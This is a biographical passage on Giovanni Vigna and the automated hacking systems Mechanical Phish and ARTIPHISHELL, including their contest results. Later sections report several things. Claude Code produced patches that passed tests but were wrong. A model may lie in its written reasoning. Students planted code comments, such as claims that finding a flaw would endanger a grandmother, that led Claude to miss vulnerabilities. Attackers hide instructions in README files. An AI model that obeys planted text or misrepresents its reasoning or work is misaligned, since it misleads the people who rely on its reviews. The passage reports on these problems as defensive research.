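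Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, like *x* in an equation. As it follows the program, it collects the conditions the input must meet to reach a given point, and a solver then computes an input that meets them. Mechanical Phish did this with angr, the SecLab's Python toolkit for analyzing compiled programs. It can load programs for several kinds of processor, map the possible routes through their code and execute them symbolically. The team made angr open source shortly after the qualifying round.

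This invented fragment defeats either method used alone. The program receives a number, `code`, and 100 characters of text.

```c
if (code != 1735289204)
    return;
int spaces = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 100; i++)
    if (text[i] == ' ')
        spaces++;
if (spaces == 20)
    crash();
```

A fuzzer gets stuck at the first line because only one of about 4.3 billion possible numbers passes, and a near miss looks the same as any other failure. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 50 days.

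Symbolic execution solves the first line immediately, but the loop is harder. Each character may or may not be a space, so the number of possible paths doubles with every pass, reaching 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Researchers call this growth path explosion. A simple engine that examines paths one by one has no good way to choose among them.

Driller, the team's combination of the two, runs the fuzzer first. Angr then retraces only the few inputs that AFL has marked as interesting, looks for branches the fuzzer has never taken, and solves for an input that takes one. In this example, angr would compute the number 1735289204 and pass it to the fuzzer, which can then keep the number fixed and vary the text. Ordinary English has nearly 20 spaces per 100 characters, so a fuzzer that started from a normal message would soon trigger the crash.

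### From crashes to exploits and patches

Mechanical Phish had two components for turning crashes into exploits. PovFuzzer changed the crashing input one byte at a time to find out which bytes controlled the next instruction's address. This was fast but failed if the program had first done arithmetic on those bytes. Rex, which was slower, used angr to work out a formula for each value in memory and tried several standard attacks. A third component, Colorguard, looked for programs that leaked secret memory without crashing.

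Mechanical Phish's patches made every program generally harder to exploit. They did not repair particular vulnerabilities, which the team had planned but lacked the people to do. One patch protected the address that a program stores when it calls a function, so that it knows where to return afterwards. A classic attack overwrites that address. The patched program scrambled the address with a random number and unscrambled it before returning, so an attacker who did not know the number could no longer choose where the program went next.

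Such protection slows a program down, and DARPA penalized slowdowns above 5%. But the organizers had compiled most of the programs without the usual speed optimizations, so Mechanical Phish added some itself, which often offset the slowdown.

The patches also used techniques from the evasive malware that Vigna's group had studied for years. A patched program checked whether it was running in QEMU, a simulator that a rival might use to analyze it, and triggered a bug that made QEMU hang. This also broke part of the organizers' live display during the final.

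### Third place

Mechanical Phish came third with 254,452 points and won $750,000. Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure, came first with 270,042 points, although it was offline for most of the second half. Xandra, from the team TECHx, came second with 262,036. Mechanical Phish stole the most flags (402) and exploited the most challenges (15), and its opponents exploited it on only 12 challenges, the fewest of any finalist.

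The system lost mainly because it patched too much. No finalist lost flags on more than 18 of the 82 challenges, but the team had expected competitors to exploit about 70% of them and had set the system to patch each program once, early on. It lost about 17,000 points, more than the gap to first place, just from the rounds it spent offline after patching. The team later recalculated the system's score for other strategies.

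| Strategy | Points | Place | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch every program early (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd | $750,000 |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd | $1,000,000 |
| Patch only after launching an exploit | 271,506 | 1st | $2,000,000 |
| Connect and do nothing | 255,678 | 3rd | $750,000 |

These figures assume that the opponents would have played the same way. They may have held back some exploits because of the patches, though the team thought this probably did not happen often.

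Mechanical Phish also had software faults. It found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits, partly because a leftover check in the code stopped it from attacking challenges made up of several programs. It analyzed network traffic for only the first 15 rounds. In earlier tests, under 2% of patches had broken a program or slowed it too much, but in the final the system had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches. The team blamed some of these problems on leaving the integration of the components until the last minute.

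Shellphish's result was partly bad luck. DARPA's speed measurements varied even for identical, unpatched programs, and Shellphish got the lowest average of the seven finalists. The team calculated that swapping its measurements with those of the luckiest finalist would have made a difference of 3.2%, slightly more than the gap between second and third place.

Shellphish published the whole system as open source. Vigna's UC Santa Barbara publication list includes two follow-ups from 2017: a game-theory model of such contests and a paper on adding human help to cyber reasoning systems. The team built another fully autonomous system for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which began in 2023.

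## The ACTION institute, ARTIPHISHELL and his views on AI agents

In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) chose UC Santa Barbara to lead ACTION, the AI Institute for Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation, with Vigna as its director. The grant is worth $20 million over five years, and 11 universities share the work, according to UC Santa Barbara's *New ACTION Institute Teams Humans and AI to Fight Cyberattacks*. Vigna's main partners at Santa Barbara are Kruegel, João Hespanha and Ambuj Singh. Dawn Song works on related projects at UC Berkeley.

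### What ACTION is trying to build

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps by itself. ACTION aims to develop agents that find vulnerabilities, detect attacks, work out who is behind them, and contain and repair the damage. Vigna argues for using AI because attacks on large systems involve too many events, happening too quickly, for human defenders to handle alone.

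Fernandez illustrated the problem with an imaginary city that runs its water and power on shared software. Attackers plant a vulnerability in the software and then take over the system in small steps, each of which looks like a glitch or an odd connection. A detector trained on known attacks doesn't recognize these steps. To stop the attackers, an agent would have to connect the steps and reason about where they lead. ACTION's researchers therefore study how agents can combine learning with expert knowledge, cooperate with each other and with people, and plan against an opponent. Vigna describes these abilities as layers of an "AI stack."

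He compares the defender to a goalkeeper, who can't cover the whole goal and has to judge from the other team's play where the shot will come. In 2026 he gave an example of how AI agents might anticipate attacks. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, could read a Reddit forum and note an internet address mentioned there. Another agent may have seen malware contact its controller at a related address. If both agents record their findings in a common format, the system can link them. Human analysts would still have a role. Singh suggested that an agent could show an expert several possible responses, with the risk and benefit of each.

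The ACTION Institute says it is funded by NSF, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM. A five-year grant from 2023 would run until 2028. The institute's recent results include CyberGym, in which Song's group at Berkeley used AI agents to find new vulnerabilities in public code, and ARTIPHISHELL, which Shellphish built with ACTION researchers. Both projects involve finding vulnerabilities before an attack, which is easier to test than defending against an attack in progress.

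### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US health research agency. Like the 2016 contest in which Mechanical Phish came third, it was for cyber reasoning systems. The systems looked for and repaired vulnerabilities in real open-source programs written in C and Java, such as the network analyzer Wireshark, instead of attacking each other as the 2016 entrants had. They had the source code and could use commercial LLMs.

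In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the seven finalists' code and the organizers' records. The organizers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on LLMs.

A system earned up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program crash or misbehave in a way a detector can catch. A patch earned up to 6 points, but only if it stopped every team's proofs of that vulnerability. Systems could also earn a point for judging whether a warning from another tool was correct, and a bonus for matching each proof with its patch. Proofs and patches earned fewer points over time, down to half at the deadline.

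For example, suppose a system has 12 hours to examine a program and submits a proof and a correct patch after three hours. Both are worth 87.5% of their full value, so the proof earns 1.75 points and the patch 5.25. Matching them adds half their sum, or 3.5 points, for a total of 10.5.

To discourage guessing, the organizers multiplied the score for each program by 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>, where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct. A system that was right half the time lost only about 6% of its score.

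### How ARTIPHISHELL worked

ARTIPHISHELL used a wider range of techniques than any other finalist. Zhang and colleagues counted 53 components, which a custom platform started as needed. UC Santa Barbara said the system had more than sixty AI agents.

The system searched for vulnerabilities in two ways at once. It used fuzzing, as in 2016, but now LLMs wrote programs that generated promising inputs for the fuzzer. It also used LLMs to read the code and pick out suspicious places. The two methods shared their results. If an LLM's input failed to trigger a vulnerability, the fuzzer could alter it further, and if the fuzzer reached suspicious code without causing a crash, an agent could take over from there.

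For example, an image viewer might have room for 256 bytes of caption text but copy as many bytes as the image file specifies.

1. Conventional code scanners and LLMs each mark places in the code that look dangerous. ARTIPHISHELL combines their verdicts in a weighted vote, and the caption code ranks high.
2. One agent works out how to reach that code and writes a short Python script that produces a valid image with a caption. Another changes the script so that the image declares a caption of 5,000 bytes. The viewer crashes, which proves the vulnerability.
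3. ARTIPHISHELL looks for the cause, which may be far from the place where the program crashed. An LLM agent investigates, while a separate component without an LLM ranks possible causes using crash records and scanner reports.
4. A patching agent adds a check that rejects captions longer than 4,096 bytes. The original proof no longer works.
5. The system fuzzes the patched viewer for five minutes and finds that a 300-byte caption still crashes it. The patching agent tries again and sets the limit at 256.

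ARTIPHISHELL had two patchers. One was an agent that worked in many steps, and the other made a single small change with the help of conventional program analysis. The system tested each patch against up to 20 proofs and the program's own tests, and used an LLM to judge whether the patch fixed the real problem. In a 2026 interview on the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *Silver Bullet Security Podcast*, Vigna described one agent writing a patch, another announcing "I'm going to try to break your patch," and the first writing a better one if the second succeeded.

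Such checks matter because a bad patch can look correct. Zhang and colleagues gave the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code, running a model from early 2025, a working proof for each planted vulnerability. Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed every automatic test, but human reviewers found 20 of them to be wrong. Many of the wrong patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, or changed what the program did.

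The ACTION Institute described ARTIPHISHELL's patches as "mathematically sound," which overstates what the system could establish. Tests, fuzzing and an LLM's opinion can expose a bad patch, but they can't prove that a patch is correct.

### Fifth place

Shellphish came fifth of seven with 135.9 points. Only the top three teams won prizes, of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Shellphish had already received $1 million in March 2024 and $2 million at the semifinal that August, according to Arizona State University's *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition*.

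| Team | Points | Patches counted | Correct patches | Spent on computing and LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 31 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 19 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 20 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 14 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 1 | $7,800 |

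The figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who report the percentage of each team's patches that were correct. The number of correct patches follows from that percentage.

All 11 of ARTIPHISHELL's patches were correct, and no other finalist had a perfect record. Zhang and colleagues attributed this both to its strict checks and to the particular vulnerabilities it happened to patch. In *AIxCC finals* (2025), Trail of Bits, which placed second, called Shellphish's approach to patching conservative. The scoring gave little reward for this caution. Theori got two thirds of its patches wrong and lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy, but still finished 75 points ahead of Shellphish.

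ARTIPHISHELL was also slow. Most teams submitted in the first quarter of the time allowed, while ARTIPHISHELL spread its submissions over the whole period. It held back each patch for at least an hour while it looked for a smaller set that covered all its proofs. In a six-hour task, an hour's delay reduced the value of a patch from 6 points to 5.5.

ARTIPHISHELL's main weakness was reliability. It proved 28 vulnerabilities, as many as Trail of Bits, but patched far fewer. Zhang and colleagues reported a configuration fault and judged that the team had over-engineered the system "at the expense of reliability," so that it missed vulnerabilities that basic methods could handle. In their own tests, an ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities, and Claude Code correctly patched 33 when given the proofs. They concluded that a system that applied such methods reliably would have finished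 in the top three. Nine years earlier, Mechanical Phish had also lost points because of faulty integration.

Together, the finalists found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. Every finalist also found at least one real, unplanted vulnerability. DARPA reported 18 of these in total, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

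DARPA said the finalists took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. The ACTION Institute described the $152 as the average cost of finding and patching a vulnerability. But Carney defined it in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* as the cost of one success of any kind, such as a proof or a correctly judged warning. The seven systems spent $359,000, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes. That number probably includes many duplicates, since one system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability. ARTIPHISHELL spent about $5,300 per correct patch, though that money also paid for its proofs and other work.

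### The company

Shellphish released ARTIPHISHELL as open source, and five members of the team founded a company of the same name. Its chief executive is Wil Gibbs, a doctoral student at Arizona State who co-led the contest team. Two other founders, Fabio Gritti and Lukas Dresel, come from the SecLab. Artiphishell's *Built by Hackers* does not list Vigna among the founders, and his home page and biography mention no role in the company.

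The company has raised about $1.5 million, according to Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder*. Its product sorts warnings from a customer's existing scanners rather than searching for new vulnerabilities. It tries to trigger each reported flaw and writes a patch if it succeeds. Gibbs said that in a test with 1,000 warnings, about 50 were real vulnerabilities.

By 2026, fixing vulnerabilities had become harder than finding them. In March, security leaders said in Otto's *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (2026) that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Safer software construction counters AI-driven threats* (2026) reported that this was pushing security teams to look beyond patching and toward building safer software.

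### Hackers, models and intent

Vigna gave his fullest public account of AI in his interview with Gary McGraw on *Silver Bullet Security Podcast 155*, which the institute announced on April 1, 2026. He compared working with LLMs to designing a car around an engine that doubles in power every six months.

McGraw asked whether a great hacker's main skill was now designing the machine that finds flaws. Vigna largely agreed. He said a hacker has to know what an LLM does well and badly, and which tools to give it. With 55 tools it becomes useless, he said, but with the right three it is "super effective." He thought choosing the tools and combining agents well still took a deep understanding of security.

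A contest Vigna had just run complicates this view. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sponsored the event, entered an AI agent with no human players in the undergraduate competition of the 2026 iCTF, and the agent beat all the student teams. Vigna did not describe how Anthropic had set up the agent, so expert preparation may have contributed. But the students also had some knowledge of security and still lost. Vigna took the result as a sign of how much hacking contests will have to change.

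Vigna expects AI to eliminate many routine vulnerabilities. He said an LLM that writes the code connecting a website to its database will usually handle logins better than most people, and will avoid SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form. McGraw was skeptical and said he would have to see it first.

Vigna thinks that logic flaws will remain, because an LLM will readily build a bad idea. His example was a social network where people share the secret words that unlock their cryptocurrency wallets. Even if the code were flawless, the users would lose their money. He said of the logic that "so far we need humans for that," and he expects future hackers to look for mistakes of this kind, such as a badly designed process for renewing a contract, while AI models compete with each other over memory errors.

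The AI Cyber Challenge can't show whether he is right. Its systems had to trigger an automatic detector, and no general detector can recognize a bad contract process, because the program does what its developers programmed it to do.

As a remedy, he proposed having the LLM question the developer. He said few programmers write design documents, but an LLM could notice, for instance, that calling two functions in a different order gives a different result, and ask which result the developer wants. It could then compare the answers with the code. He presented this as an idea he wanted to explore, and conceded that LLMs can't yet capture intent well enough.

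### Text as code

McGraw asked about attacks in which an AI agent with legitimate access does something harmful. Vigna answered that people had not fully realized that "the new source code is English." A README file, which introduces a software package, used to be harmless text for human readers, but an agent may now read it and follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there. He called a group of such agents a swarm of "confused deputies," the security term for programs tricked into misusing their authority.

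While preparing the iCTF, Vigna had seen how suggestible the models can be. An AI solved one challenge in 58 seconds, so the organizers looked for puzzles that people could solve but AI could not. Vigna designed a complicated one, which took Claude two hours. His students simply added code comments claiming that the code had no vulnerability, or that finding one would endanger national security or someone's grandmother. In some cases, the AI then failed to find the flaw.

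This is an anecdote, and Vigna gave no success rate. An attacker could also use the trick, adding similar comments to malicious code so that an AI reviewer overlooks it.

### Explaining what a model did

McGraw also asked whether researchers would need a debugger for neural networks, a tool for examining the calculations inside a model. Vigna called that field very important but said he did not work in it and tended to treat LLMs as black boxes. He expects explanations to come from a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and from its exchanges with its tools.

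McGraw objected that the model might be "just lying" in its written reasoning. "Absolutely," Vigna answered, and called this a new challenge. He compared it to the film that gave gaslighting its name, in which a husband secretly dims the lights and tells his wife she is imagining it. She learns the truth when a visitor sees the lights flicker too. It is unclear who could provide that outside confirmation for an LLM, and the two men left open whether researchers would have to look inside the model after all.

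The exchanges with tools are the stronger part of Vigna's proposal. If the tools keep their own records, those records will show that a model opened a file or sent a message, whatever the model writes about its reasons. But they show only what the agent did, so McGraw's objection still applies when an investigator wants to know why.

### Risk and human control

Vigna and Song also spoke to Matteo Wong of The Atlantic for *Chatbots Are Becoming Really, Really Good Criminals*, an article about hackers who used Anthropic's Claude Code to do most of the work in a spying campaign. Anthropic strongly suspected that the hackers worked for the Chinese government. The ACTION Institute's summary of the article quotes Wong's description of an arms race in which the same tools help attackers break into systems and defenders repair them, but it does not quote Vigna.

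Vigna made his clearest statement on the risks of AI in ACTION's early days, when he told UC Santa Barbara, "We want to have ethical AI," and added that AI should not make decisions that could cause harm. He wanted a human "in the loop," but in a targeted way that made the best use of that person's abilities. In 2026, however, he told McGraw that he was really interested in fully autonomous systems. The two positions are compatible if full autonomy is limited to contests and research, and people approve the risky decisions in real networks. Vigna has not said which decisions he would reserve for people, and he does not appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation.
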